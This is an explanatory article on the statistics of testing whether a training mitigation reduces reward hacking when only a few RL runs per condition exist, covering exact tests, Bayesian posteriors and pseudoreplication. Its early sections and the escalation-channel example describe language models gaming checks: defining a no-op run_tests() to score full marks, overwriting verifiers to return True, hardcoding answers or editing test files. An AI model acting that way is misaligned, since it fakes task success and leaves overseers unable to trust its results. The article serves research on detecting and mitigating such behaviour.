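# Testing whether a mitigation reduced reward hacking when each condition has few training runs

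## What is compared when some training runs hack and others do not

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind of answer more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model learns to exploit a flaw in the scoring and collects the reward without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers try to prevent it by changing the training, such as by adding a monitor that penalises suspicious answers or switching to easier problems. To test such a mitigation, they train the model several times with it and several times without it, then count the runs in which the model learned to hack. Training is expensive, so the counts tend to be small. For example, the model might learn to hack in three of five runs without the mitigation and in none of five with it, and it is not obvious how strongly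 that shows the mitigation works.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on programming puzzles whose reward could be hacked. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. An answer earns 3.0 points for passing every test and another 0.5 for being Python code that compiles. But an answer may define its own run_tests(), which replaces the real one. A one-line replacement that does nothing never reports a failure, so a wrong solution earns the full 3.5 points. The model learned this hack without being prompted to. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one model learned a similar hack, overwriting a verification function so that it returned True, while another changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach.

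A *run* is one training of a model from start to finish under a fixed recipe, with its own random seed (the number that starts the software's random-number generators). A *rollout* is one response that the model generates during a run. Wong and colleagues had the model write 16 answers to each of 16 problems at every step for 400 steps, or 102,400 rollouts per run. Each run used 8 to 12 hours of processor time on a high-end graphics processor. An *arm* is all the runs that share a condition, such as the baseline or the mitigation.

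Runs with the same recipe can end differently because the recipe leaves much to chance. In the coding experiment, the seed mainly determined the order in which the model saw the problems. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained on small grid worlds, it also set the initial weights and the random choice of actions during training. Fixing the seed does not remove all the variation. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that leftover randomness in standard training software can make two runs with the same seed differ. Rounding is part of the reason. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) explains that computers round at each operation, so mathematically identical sums can give different results when the processor carries out the operations in a different order.

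Reinforcement learning can turn these small differences into large ones. A hack that never appears in the rollouts earns no reward, so training cannot strengthen it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), which studies models that learn to fool an automated judge, notes that GRPO, the algorithm that Wong and colleagues also used, reinforces the strings that the model actually samples. If one answer to a hard problem succeeds through a lucky overwrite and the other fifteen fail, training strongly reinforces the overwrite, while a run that happens to miss it keeps learning to program. In *hacktrace* (2026), ten runs that differed only in their seed ended variously in hacking, honest behaviour and collapse, where the model no longer produced useful answers.

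### The two-by-two table

An experiment of this kind reduces to four numbers. For the result above they are:

| | Hacked | Did not hack | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline arm | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Mitigated arm | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Both arms | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The table doesn't show when hacking began (its *onset*) or whether a clean run might have hacked with more training. Statisticians would call the onset in such a run *censored*.

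Sorting runs into the two columns requires a rule. Wong and colleagues count a model as hacking at a given step if more of its training responses exploit the loophole than are correct. They also put runs whose answers have degenerated in the hacking column. Other thresholds would be defensible. But with five runs per arm, moving one run across the threshold changes that arm's hacking rate by 20 percentage points, so a researcher who chooses the threshold after looking at the results can strongly influence them. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* defines p-hacking as taking inappropriate steps, consciously or innocently, to obtain a significant result, and a threshold chosen late fits that definition even if the researcher meant no harm. Writing the rule down first prevents this. *Memory or a Clock?* did so with a plan file that fixed the study, the task, the training budget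 and the seeds before any run started.

### What the statistical terms mean

Suppose, as an easier case than the table, that a laboratory has trained enough baseline runs to know that the hacking rate is one half. It then trains five runs with a mitigation, and none hacks.

The *null hypothesis* is that the mitigation does nothing, so that a mitigated run, like an unmitigated one, has a ½ chance of hacking. Five mitigated runs would then all stay clean with probability (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.031. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the mitigation had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a large p-value as only an absence of evidence against the null hypothesis, which does not show that the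 hypothesis is true.

The p-value of 0.031 comes from a *one-sided* test, which counts only results that favour the mitigation as extreme. A *two-sided* test also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, since a mitigation might make hacking worse. Adding the chance that all five runs hack, another 1/32, raises the p-value to about 0.063, which is no longer significant. Krishnamachari recommends two-sided tests by default, unless the researcher had a strong reason to expect one direction and committed to it before seeing the data. With so few runs, the choice of test can change the conclusion, which is a good reason to make it in advance.

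*Power* is the probability that a planned comparison will detect an effect of a stated size. In the one-sided version of the example, the result is significant only if none of the five runs hack, because even one hacked run raises the p-value to 0.19. If the mitigation cuts the hacking rate from 50% to 10%, the probability that all five runs stay clean is 0.9⁵, so the power is 59%. If it cuts the rate to 25%, which many people would consider a useful mitigation, the power is only 24%, so the experiment would miss the effect about three times in four.

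In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes which hacking rates are plausible before the data come in, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The average of the posterior, called the *posterior mean*, is a natural single estimate of the rate. If the prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the posterior mean after h hacked runs out of n is (h + 1)/(n + 2). One clean run therefore gives an estimate of one third, whereas the raw proportion would be zero. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* uses a similar formula, (h + ½)/(n + 1), to estimate how often a model produces a given exploit before reinforcement learning begins. An exploit that never appeared in 4,000 sampled answers would still get a rate of about one in 8,000, which seems right for an exploit that a longer search might find. The analyst can also use the posteriors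 of two arms to compute a *posterior probability*, such as the probability that the mitigation lowers the hacking rate.

The real table is harder to interpret than the worked example because the baseline rate is unknown. Only five runs are available to estimate it, and luck may have affected the results in both arms.

### Why the run is the unit

Each run contains thousands of rollouts, but treating them as independent samples greatly overstates the evidence. Suppose the experimenters save 2,000 rollouts from each of the ten runs, and a hacked run hacks on essentially every rollout while a clean run hacks on none. The baseline arm then has 6,000 hacks out of 10,000 rollouts, and the mitigated arm has none out of 10,000. A test that treats these rollouts as independent gives a p-value with more than two thousand zeros after the decimal point, even though each arm still has only five runs.

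This error is called *pseudoreplication*. Krishnamachari illustrates it with a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a sample size of a million, when the student has "one experimental unit, observed a million times". Biologists have struggled with the same problem for decades. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal experiments that treated parents and measured the effects in their offspring. Regulators give clear guidance on what to count in this design, but only 22% of the studies replicated the right unit. Another 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

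The right unit to compare is the experimental unit, which *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment. The paper distinguishes it from the observational unit, which is the thing measured. A mitigation is part of a training recipe, and a researcher applies the recipe to a whole run, so the run is the experimental unit. The rollouts within a run are not independent, because they all come from one evolving set of weights and the early ones shape the later ones. If the model happens to discover the overwrite at step 80, that single discovery leads to tens of thousands of later hacks.

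Counting rollouts exaggerates real effects and also produces false ones. If a mitigation does nothing and half of training runs hack with or without it, two arms of five runs each will still contain different numbers of hacked runs about 75% of the time by chance. A difference of even one run amounts to 2,000 rollouts, which is overwhelmingly significant in a rollout-level test. The test's false positive rate is therefore about 75% instead of the intended 5%.

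Scoring each run on more rollouts makes the comparison more precise, but only up to a point. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, split the variance of a run's measured score into σ², the real variation between runs, and v, the noise from scoring each run on a limited number of test items. If every run has its own fresh test sample, the average over n runs has variance (σ² + v)/n. A larger test sample reduces v but not σ², so once v is small, only more runs make the comparison more precise. Their paper concerns classifiers, but the same algebra applies to a hacking rate measured on rollouts.

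*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how a single run can mislead. It reports three runs for each of two reward designs, and every run showed a statistically significant effect compared with its own controls. For one design, the three estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A team that had trained only the second run would have reported a significant effect in the opposite direction from the other two.

Careful papers already use the number of training runs as the sample size. *PAVE* (2026), on robot policies, evaluates three runs per task and method on 100 trials each and reports a sample size of three. Wong and colleagues likewise judge their interventions mainly by the share of seeds that hacked. In an appendix, they analyze individual rollouts to find which features of a hacking answer help it get past the judge, and they warn that rollouts from the same run are not independent, so the p-values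 are approximate. The warning matters most for the weakest results. Printing "All tests passed!" had a correlation of only −0.035 with the judge's accuracy, with a p-value of 0.010. A correlation that small reaches that p-value only if the test treats about 5,400 rollouts as independent. The stronger patterns they list may well survive a stricter analysis, but it is hard to be confident about this one.

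### When responses can be the unit

Counting responses is still valid when the claim is about a model that already exists. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave eight finished models coding problems with defective tests and varied their working environment, without training any of them. Some conditions included an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a suspected defect to a human reviewer. Some included a written policy against reward hacking, and one included both. Each model made 45 attempts per condition, five at each of nine problems. An attempt counted as a hack if the model hardcoded an answer or modified the test files, a definition preregistered before the analysis. Across all eight models, hacking fell from 85 of 360 attempts to 19 of 360 with the channel and the policy together.

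Here the experimenter assigns each attempt to a condition, and the model's weights do not change between attempts. For each model, Gomez compared the counts with a two-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two-by-two tables. With 45 attempts per condition, the smallest difference the test could detect with 80% power was 14 percentage points for a model that hacked 15% of the time at baseline, and 22 points for one that hacked 30% of the time. Even 45 attempts per condition can therefore miss sizeable effects. Grok 4.5 went from 17 hacks to none, and the two-sided p-value, computed from those counts, is about two in a million. Claude Fable 5 went from 5 hacks to none, with a p-value of 0.056.

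These counts support a claim about these models in these conditions. The 45 attempts by Claude Fable 5 all come from one training run, so they cannot show whether a second run with the same recipe would have produced a model that hacks as often.

The unit can also change within the study. The nine problems had baseline hacking rates from 2.5% to 77.5%, so for a claim about defective problems in general, repeated attempts at the same problem partly duplicate one another. Gomez measures this overlap with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of attempts per problem and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between problems. With 40 attempts per problem and an ICC of 0.31, the design effect is about 13, and the 360 attempts in a condition carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The main analysis therefore used a regression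 that allows for differences between problems and between models.

The same formula applies to rollouts within runs. Suppose there are five runs with 2,000 rollouts each. If some runs hack on every rollout and the others on none, all the variation is between runs, so the ICC is 1 and the design effect is 2,000. The 10,000 rollouts then give as much information as five independent rollouts. If half the variation were between runs, they would give as much as about ten.

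## Three of five against zero of five: what exact tests say

The usual test for a table this small is Fisher's exact test. It treats the total number of hacked runs (three of ten in the example) as fixed. If the mitigation does nothing, every set of three runs was equally likely to be the three that hacked, whichever arms they were in. The p-value is the share of these sets that favor the mitigation at least as strongly as the actual result does.

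### Fisher's test by hand

There are 120 ways to pick three runs out of ten. In 10 of them, all three hacked runs are in the baseline arm, because there are 10 ways to pick three of its five runs. In 50, two hacked runs are in the baseline arm and one is in the mitigated arm, because there are 10 ways to pick the pair and 5 ways to pick the single run. By symmetry, there are also 50 ways to have one in the baseline arm and two in the mitigated arm, and 10 ways to have all three in the mitigated arm.

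| Hacked in baseline arm | Hacked in mitigated arm | Arrangements | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 0.417 |
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 0.083 |

The one-sided p-value is therefore 10/120, or 0.083. Adding the ten arrangements that put all three hacked runs in the mitigated arm gives a two-sided p-value of 20/120, or 0.167, and neither p-value is below 0.05.

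For arms of any size, the *hypergeometric* formula gives the probability that a of the m hacked runs fall in the baseline arm:

P(a) = C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, m − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, m)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs in the baseline and mitigated arms, and C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the table above, this is C(5, 3) × C(5, 0) / C(10, 3) = 10 × 1 / 120. A large part of the test's appeal is that the formula does not require the underlying hacking rate, which nobody knows.

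The p-value of 0.167 is not the probability that the mitigation is useless. A Bayesian analysis of the same counts with uniform priors gives a 97% probability that the mitigation lowers the hacking rate.

### Which results can be significant

With three hacked runs in total, three against zero is the most lopsided split there is. So in an experiment with five runs per arm and three hacked runs, Fisher's test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.167, even if the mitigation works perfectly. Only three results that favour the mitigation get below 0.05:

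| Baseline arm | Mitigated arm | Arrangements at least as favourable | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 210 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 252 | 0.008 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 210 | 0.048 |

Some results that look convincing are not on the list. Four of five against one of five has a p-value of 0.21, and five of five against two of five has a p-value of 0.167, the same as the original example.

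The first and last rows have the same p-value but different implications. Frank Yates discussed the same pair of results for an imaginary vaccine trial in *Tests of Significance for 2 x 2 Contingency Tables* (1984). If all five controls and one of five vaccinated subjects fall ill, the vaccine does not always work. If four controls and no vaccinated subjects fall ill, it follows only that at least one subject was never at risk. Likewise, the mitigation can fail if reward hacking appears in all five baseline runs and one of five mitigated runs, but it may never fail if hacking appears in four baseline runs and no mitigated runs.

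Yates also thought that experimenters should separate results that count against an effect from results that could not have shown one. In one of his examples, a wartime test of armour-piercing shot, inspectors fired a sample from each new batch and a sample of standard shot at the same plate. If the plate was so hard that almost nothing went through, or so soft that almost everything did, the comparison could not reveal a bad batch. Yates wanted such tests labelled "No verdict". The same label would suit many mitigation studies. If only one or two of ten runs hack, there is too little hacking to test the mitigation, and reporting "no significant difference" is misleading.

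The lowest p-value that an experiment of a given size can produce follows from the same counting. With n runs per arm, the clearest possible result is that every baseline run hacks and no mitigated run does. There are then n hacked runs among 2n, and only one of the C(2n, n) arrangements puts them all in the baseline arm. Doubling for the two-sided test gives a smallest attainable p-value of 2/C(2n, n):

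| Runs per arm | C(2n, n) | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

With three runs per arm, a two-sided Fisher's test can never be significant at the 5% level. With four, it can be significant only if every baseline run hacks and no mitigated run does. A single exception, such as a baseline run that doesn't hack, raises the p-value to 0.14.

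The number 70 also appears in Fisher's best-known illustration of the test. A lady claimed that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. In Fisher's design, she tasted eight cups, four of each kind. Someone who was only guessing would sort them all correctly one time in 70. Because she knew that there were four of each, both sets of totals in the table were fixed in advance. In a training experiment, only the number of runs per arm is fixed in advance, because the laboratory doesn't choose how many runs will hack.

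### Tests that do not fix the total

If the laboratory repeated the whole experiment, it might see one hacked run in total, or six. An *unconditional* exact test allows for this by fixing only the number of runs in each arm and considering all 36 possible results, from zero against zero to five against five. George Barnard proposed the first such test in *A New Test for 2 × 2 Tables* (1945).

The difficulty is that the probability of each result now depends on the hacking rate. Suppose the mitigation does nothing, so that runs in both arms hack at the same rate r. The probability of a hacked runs in the baseline arm and b in the mitigated arm is

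C(5, a) × C(5, b) × r^(a+b) × (1 − r)^(10−a−b)

Fisher's test doesn't need to know r, because the probabilities of all results with the same total contain the same powers of r and 1 − r, which cancel. An unconditional test instead assumes the worst-case rate. *Tests for 2 x 2 Tables in Clinical Trials* (Hasselblad and Lokhnygina, 2007) sets out the steps. The analyst ranks the possible results by how strongly they favour the treatment, picks a value of r, and adds up the probabilities of the observed result and all others that rank at least as high. The analyst repeats this for every r between 0 and 1. The largest sum is the p-value, so the chance of a result at least this extreme cannot be higher than that, whatever the true rate is.

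For three of five against zero of five, five results rank at least as high: 3–0, 4–0, 5–0, 5–1 and 5–2, with the baseline count first. The 5–2 result belongs there because it is the mirror image of 3–0, with clean runs and hacked runs exchanged. Their combined probability is

10r³(1 − r)⁷ + 5r⁴(1 − r)⁶ + r⁵(1 − r)⁵ + 5r⁶(1 − r)⁴ + 10r⁷(1 − r)³

This probability is 0.019 if r is 20% and 31/1024, or 0.030, if r is 50%. Its maximum is about 0.031, when r is near 38% or, by symmetry, near 62%. The two-sided p-value is twice that maximum, about 0.062, because it also counts the five mirror-image results in which the mitigated arm hacks more.

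That is far below Fisher's 0.167 because the unconditional p-value is a weighted average over all possible totals of hacked runs. If exactly three runs hack, the chance of a result in the list is 0.083 on one side, as in Fisher's test. If four hack, it is 0.024, because only 4–0 qualifies. If five hack, it is 0.004, and if two or fewer hack, it is zero. Averaging 0.083 with these smaller numbers gives a result below 0.083.

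Unconditional tests differ in how they rank the results. Barnard's full version, from 1947, starts with the most extreme result and repeatedly adds whichever neighbour raises the p-value least. Others rank results by the difference between the two proportions divided by its standard error. Boschloo's test, from 1970, ranks results by their p-values in Fisher's test and keeps only the order. In this example, all three methods select the same five results and give a p-value of 0.062.

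This kind of agreement is not guaranteed. Ranking by the difference in hacking rates would tie four against one with three against zero, because both differ by 60 percentage points. That tie adds another 25 equally likely outcomes at r = 50% and raises the two-sided p-value to 0.109. In *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2017), Fay and Hunsberger advise breaking such ties, which can only lower the p-values. Boschloo's ranking also has the advantage that its p-value is never higher than Fisher's for the same table.

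The difference between Fisher's test and the unconditional test matters most in the smallest experiments. When three of three baseline runs hack and none of three mitigated runs does, Fisher's test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, while the unconditional test gives 2/64, or 0.031.

### The mid-p correction

A third approach, the *mid-p* value, keeps Fisher's calculation but counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. With three hacked runs in total, no result is more extreme than three against zero, so the one-sided mid-p is half of 10/120, or 0.042, and the two-sided mid-p is 0.083. The R Project's *Regression tests for mid-p confidence intervals and mid-p-values* (2026), a log of automatic checks on a statistics package, gives the same one-sided values for this table, 0.0833 for Fisher's test and 0.0417 for mid-p. It matches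 them to tables that Barnard published in 1989.

Halving the probability of the observed result corrects a distortion in exact p-values. If a treatment does nothing, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of one half. In a small table only a few p-values are possible, and because each one includes the whole probability of the observed result, they are too high on average. Lydersen (2018), in *Analysis of 2x2 contingency tables*, notes that mid-p values average one half and are close to evenly spread.

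If there is no effect, a researcher who calls a result significant when an exact p-value is below 0.05 will be wrong at most 5% of the time. Mid-p doesn't guarantee this, and its error rate can go slightly over 5%. Hasselblad and Lokhnygina found a maximum of 5.7% with 50 subjects per arm. But with five runs per arm, the mid-p test's error rate at the 5% threshold is at most 3.1% one-sided and 2.1% two-sided.

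The results for three of five against zero of five are:

| Test | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Mid-p | 0.042 | 0.083 |
| Barnard's or Boschloo's test | 0.031 | 0.062 |
| Chi-squared test, uncorrected | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The last row uses the chi-squared test, which is an approximation for large samples. A common rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least five in every cell of the table, but here the expected number of hacked runs is 1.5 per arm. A team that relied on this test would report a significant result that no exact test supports.

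The choice among the other three tests matters less than the table suggests. With five runs per arm and a two-sided 5% threshold, the same results are significant under Fisher's test, mid-p and Boschloo's test: 4–0, 5–0, 5–1 and their mirror images. The three tests give different p-values for 3–0, but all are above 5%.

### The dispute over conditioning on the total

Statisticians have argued for 80 years about whether an exact test should treat the total number of responders as fixed. In Barnard's original example, all three subjects in one arm responded and none of the three in the other did. The probability of that table is 1/64 if each subject has an even chance of responding, and lower for any other shared rate. Fisher's test, which fixes the total, gives 1/20. Barnard concluded that his test was more powerful.

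Yates replied that 1/64 is the product of 20/64, the probability that exactly three of the six subjects respond, and 1/20, the probability that, given three responders, all are in a specified arm. The disagreement is about whether 20/64 belongs in the calculation. Fisher and Yates thought it did not, because the number of responders only determines how sensitive the experiment is and is not evidence about which arm does better.

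Yates supported this with a card game. A dealer deals five cards face down from each of two shuffled packs, and a player bets that the first hand has at least three more red cards than the second. Ignoring the small effect of dealing without replacement, the chance of winning is 5.5%. The dealer then shuffles the ten cards together and turns them over, so the players can see how many are red but not which pack each came from. If five are red, the chance that the bet has won is 10%. With four it is 2%, and with two it is zero. A player who sticks to 5.5% will lose money to one who uses the total. On this view, an experimenter who has seen the total should use it too.

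Randomisation provides another argument for Fisher's test. Suppose a laboratory has ten seeds and randomly assigns five of them to the mitigated arm. If the mitigation does nothing and the seed fully determines how a run turns out, the same three seeds produce hacking whichever arm they are assigned to. Only the assignment is random, and its probabilities are exactly the ones Fisher's test uses.

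Real training doesn't fit this picture exactly. A seed does not fully determine a run, and a lab may draw fresh seeds for each arm, which is more like taking two separate samples. Some of Yates's opponents accepted Fisher's test for randomised trials but not for separate samples. Yates considered the two situations equivalent, since drawing ten subjects from a population and splitting them at random is the same as drawing two groups of five.

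Barnard came to agree with Fisher within a few years of proposing his test. In the published discussion of Yates's paper, he measured how much information the total number of responders contains about the effect. For the perfect split with three per arm, he compared the hypothesis of no effect with that of a large one, an odds ratio of about 7.4. The split of responders between the arms favoured the large effect by a factor of 8.4, while the total alone favoured it by a factor of 1.17. On a logarithmic scale, the split has almost 14 times as much information as the total. Ignoring the total therefore loses very little information about the effect, although Fisher's argument would ideally require that it lose none.

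Practice has moved away from Fisher's exact test, mainly because of its low power. With five runs per arm, the two-sided test at the 5% level produces false positives at most 2.1% of the time, and less than 0.5% of the time if both arms have a true hacking rate of 20%. The test is therefore much stricter than its nominal level, so it misses more real effects. In 2009 Stian Lydersen, Morten Fagerland and Petter Laake reviewed the options and recommended unconditional tests or mid-p. *Against the systematic use of Fisher's exact test* (2010), a blog post, reproduces their abstract, which concludes that the traditional version of Fisher's test "should practically never be used". Lydersen and his colleagues objected to earlier practice mainly because the old reason for avoiding unconditional tests, their long computing time, no longer applied.

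Yates had anticipated the complaint that exact tests are too strict, and he blamed the 5% threshold. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the probability of eight or more heads is 0.055 and the probability of nine or more is 0.011. A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires at least nine heads, and it rejects a fair coin only 1.1% of the time. This strictness comes from the fixed threshold rather than from a fault in the binomial distribution. Yates recommended reporting the actual p-value instead of sorting results into significant and non-significant.

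Fay and Hunsberger review both families of tests and conclude that no method has every desirable property. With Fisher's one-sided test at the 2.5% level and true rates of 80% and 1%, the chance of detecting the difference falls from 72% with five subjects per arm to 63% with six. Unconditional tests can also give odd results. One version gives p = 0.0496 for five of nine against seven of seven, but adding an eighth subject to the second group raises the p-value above 0.05 whether that subject succeeds or fails. Fay and Hunsberger suggest Fisher's one-sided tests where speed matters, unconditional tests where power matters, and mid-p where a strict guarantee is not vital.

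Boschloo's test seems the better choice for a mitigation study that fixes its threshold in advance. The threshold is meant to control how often a useless mitigation passes, and Boschloo's test does this while losing less power than Fisher's. Yates's argument is stronger when a reader wants to know how strong the evidence in one finished table is. Three hacked runs provide little information, and Fisher's p-value reflects that more directly.

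Both positions are defensible, but the choice between them can decide whether a result is significant at the 5% level. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake, in *Alternativer til Fishers eksakte test* (2019), use the example of a trial of adrenaline doses for children with cardiac arrest, in which 7 of 34 survived for 24 hours on the standard dose and 1 of 34 on the high dose. Fisher's two-sided p-value is 0.054, an unconditional test gives 0.029 and mid-p gives 0.030. They consider unconditional tests the gold standard, but insist that nobody should pick the test by looking for the lowest p-value.

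An analyst who uses an unconditional test still has choices to make that can change the p-value. A popular refinement by Berger and Boos searches for the worst case only among common rates that are plausible given the data, and adds a small penalty for leaving out the rest. In one of Lydersen's examples, this lowers the p-value from 0.082 to 0.0499. It would not help with three of five against zero of five, because the worst case there, a common rate of 38%, is plausible.

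Hasselblad and Lokhnygina describe a case in which Fisher's stricter test might have given better guidance. In a pilot trial of a drug for cardiogenic shock, 4 of 15 treated patients died, against 10 of 15 controls. The published p-value was 0.028, which fits an uncorrected chi-squared test. Barnard's test gives 0.035, mid-p 0.037 and Fisher's test 0.066. A second trial found no evidence that the drug worked. The two trials differed in important ways, so this does not settle which test was right. Still, a result that is significant on some reasonable tests and not on others is a weak basis for a strong claim.

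### When a one-sided test is legitimate

The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test affects this example more than the choice of exact test. At a two-sided 5% threshold, three against zero is not significant under any of the exact tests, while at a one-sided 5% threshold it is significant under Boschloo's test and mid-p but not under Fisher's. A team that has seen this table has an obvious incentive to claim that it was only ever interested in one direction.

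A one-sided test is appropriate if a team would make the same decision and write the same report whether the mitigation had no effect or increased hacking. The decision would be the same, because the team would drop the mitigation either way. But an increase would usually be worth reporting. For example, a monitor that penalises suspicious answers might push a model towards hacks that the monitor cannot detect. A team that found five hacked runs with the monitor and one without would surely want to publish that, and a team that would report an increase is in effect running a two-sided test.

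Fay and Hunsberger point out that, in practice, researchers treat a two-sided test as a choice among three conclusions: the treatment helps, it harms, or the data are inconclusive. They recommend running two one-sided tests, each at half the overall level. A one-sided claim at 2.5% then requires the same evidence as a two-sided claim at 5%. The one-sided p-values of 0.083, 0.042 and 0.031 are all above that 2.5% threshold. Declaring a test one-sided while keeping the 5% threshold doubles the accepted rate of false positives in the favoured direction. That may be reasonable when runs are expensive and the next step is only a larger experiment.

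With arms of equal size, the two-sided Fisher p-value is twice the one-sided one. With unequal arms, statisticians disagree about what "equally extreme in the other direction" means. Suppose the laboratory trains five more baseline runs and three of them hack, giving six of ten against zero of five. The one-sided p-value is 210/5005, or 0.042, and doubling it gives 0.084. The more common definition adds up the probabilities of all splits that are no more probable than the observed one. The only such split in the other direction has all five mitigated runs hacking. Its probability is 0.002, so the two-sided p-value is 0.044. The result is therefore significant at the 0.05 level under the more common definition, but not if the one-sided value is doubled.

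*Exact Tests and Confidence Intervals for 2x2 Tables* (Fay, Hunsberger and colleagues, 2024), the manual for a statistics package, lists both definitions and a third. The standard function for Fisher's test in the R programming language uses the definition that gives 0.044, so many researchers will report that number without knowing there are other definitions. Fisher preferred doubling. Replying to a colleague who raised the problem in 1946, he argued that an experimenter could decide in advance to act if the probability fell below one in forty in either direction, which is equivalent to doubling the observed probability and comparing it with one in twenty. Doubling also supports a claim about direction, which is what researchers testing a mitigation want to make, so it is the safer convention for experiments with extra baseline runs.

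### How much hacking zero of five allows

These p-values don't measure how well the mitigation works. Even after five clean runs, the hacking rate under the mitigation could still be substantial. If mitigated runs hack at rate r, all five stay clean with probability (1 − r)⁵. That probability falls to 5% when r is 45%, so 45% is the one-sided 95% upper limit on the hacking rate. Yates gives an upper limit of 52%, using 2.5% instead of 5%, as is usual for a two-sided interval.

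The baseline rate is just as uncertain. For three hacked runs of five, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 15% to 95%. These results could have come from a mitigation that cuts hacking from 95% to almost zero, or from one that has no effect, with a hacking rate of 30% in both arms. More clean runs would narrow the range for the mitigated arm slowly. Even ten clean runs out of ten would leave an upper limit of 26% on its hacking rate.

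## The same five-run result as a Bayesian comparison

A laboratory deciding whether to use a mitigation usually wants to know how likely it is, given the counts, that the mitigation lowers the hacking rate. A Bayesian analysis can give this probability, which a p-value does not, but the analyst first has to choose a prior for the hacking rate in each arm.

### Updating the two hacking rates

The usual prior for an unknown rate is a *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1) for rates x between 0 and 1, and its mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it is the uniform prior. Updating only takes addition, because each hacked run adds one to a and each clean run adds one to b. Three of five and zero of five therefore give these posteriors:

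| Arm | Posterior | Mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Beta(4, 3) | 57% | 22% to 88% |
| Mitigated | Beta(1, 6) | 14% | 0.4% to 46% |

A 95% *credible interval* has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the prior. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compares such intervals with the normal-approximation intervals that most language model evaluations report. For an arm with no hacked runs, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that five clean runs prove the mitigation never fails. In simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, the approximate intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have, while the Bayesian intervals were close to the target. The main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they draw the true rates from the same uniform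 distribution used as the prior. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the approximate ones.

To compare the arms, call the baseline rate p and the mitigated rate q. The mitigation fails to lower the rate if q is above p. Under Beta(1, 6), the probability that q is above any given value x is (1 − x)⁶. Averaging this over the baseline posterior, whose density is 60x³(1 − x)², gives

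P(q > p) = 60 ∫ x³(1 − x)⁸ dx = 60 × 3! × 8!/12! = 1/33

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The probability that the mitigation lowers the hacking rate is therefore 32/33, or 0.97.

This calculation treats the two arms as separate samples. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, reports a result of three of five against zero of five, but it uses the same five seeds in both arms. A test on matched seeds uses only the three pairs whose outcomes differ. If the condition made no difference, all three would favour the same condition with probability 2 × (½)³, or 0.25, which is the p-value the paper reports. The Bayesian answer is also weaker for matched seeds. With a uniform prior on the chance that a differing pair favours the first condition, three out of three gives a probability of 15/16, or 0.94, that this chance is above one half.

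### Why 0.97 looks so much stronger than 0.167

Fisher's two-sided p-value for this table is 0.167, while the posterior probability that the mitigation does not help is 0.03. Half of Fisher's figure comes from results in which the mitigated arm hacks more, which have no counterpart in the posterior calculation, so the one-sided p-value of 1/12 (0.083) is the fairer comparison. Howard (1998) also prefers the one-sided value in *The 2 × 2 Table*, arguing that the two rates are almost never exactly equal and only the direction of the difference is in doubt.

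The prior accounts for the rest. In 1969 Altham derived an exact relationship between Fisher's p-value and a posterior probability. For this table, the analyst gives the baseline rate a Beta(0, 1) prior and the mitigated rate a Beta(1, 0) prior. The posteriors are then Beta(3, 3) and Beta(1, 5), and the probability of no reduction is

P(q > p) = 30 ∫ x²(1 − x)⁷ dx = 30 × 2! × 7!/10! = 1/12

which is exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value. These are strange priors. Beta(0, 1) has a density proportional to 1/x, which piles up so steeply near zero that its total is infinite, and Beta(1, 0) does the same near one. An analyst who held them would start out convinced that unmitigated runs almost never hack and mitigated runs almost always do. As Bowyer and colleagues point out, this helps explain why intervals based on Fisher's test are wider than they need to be.

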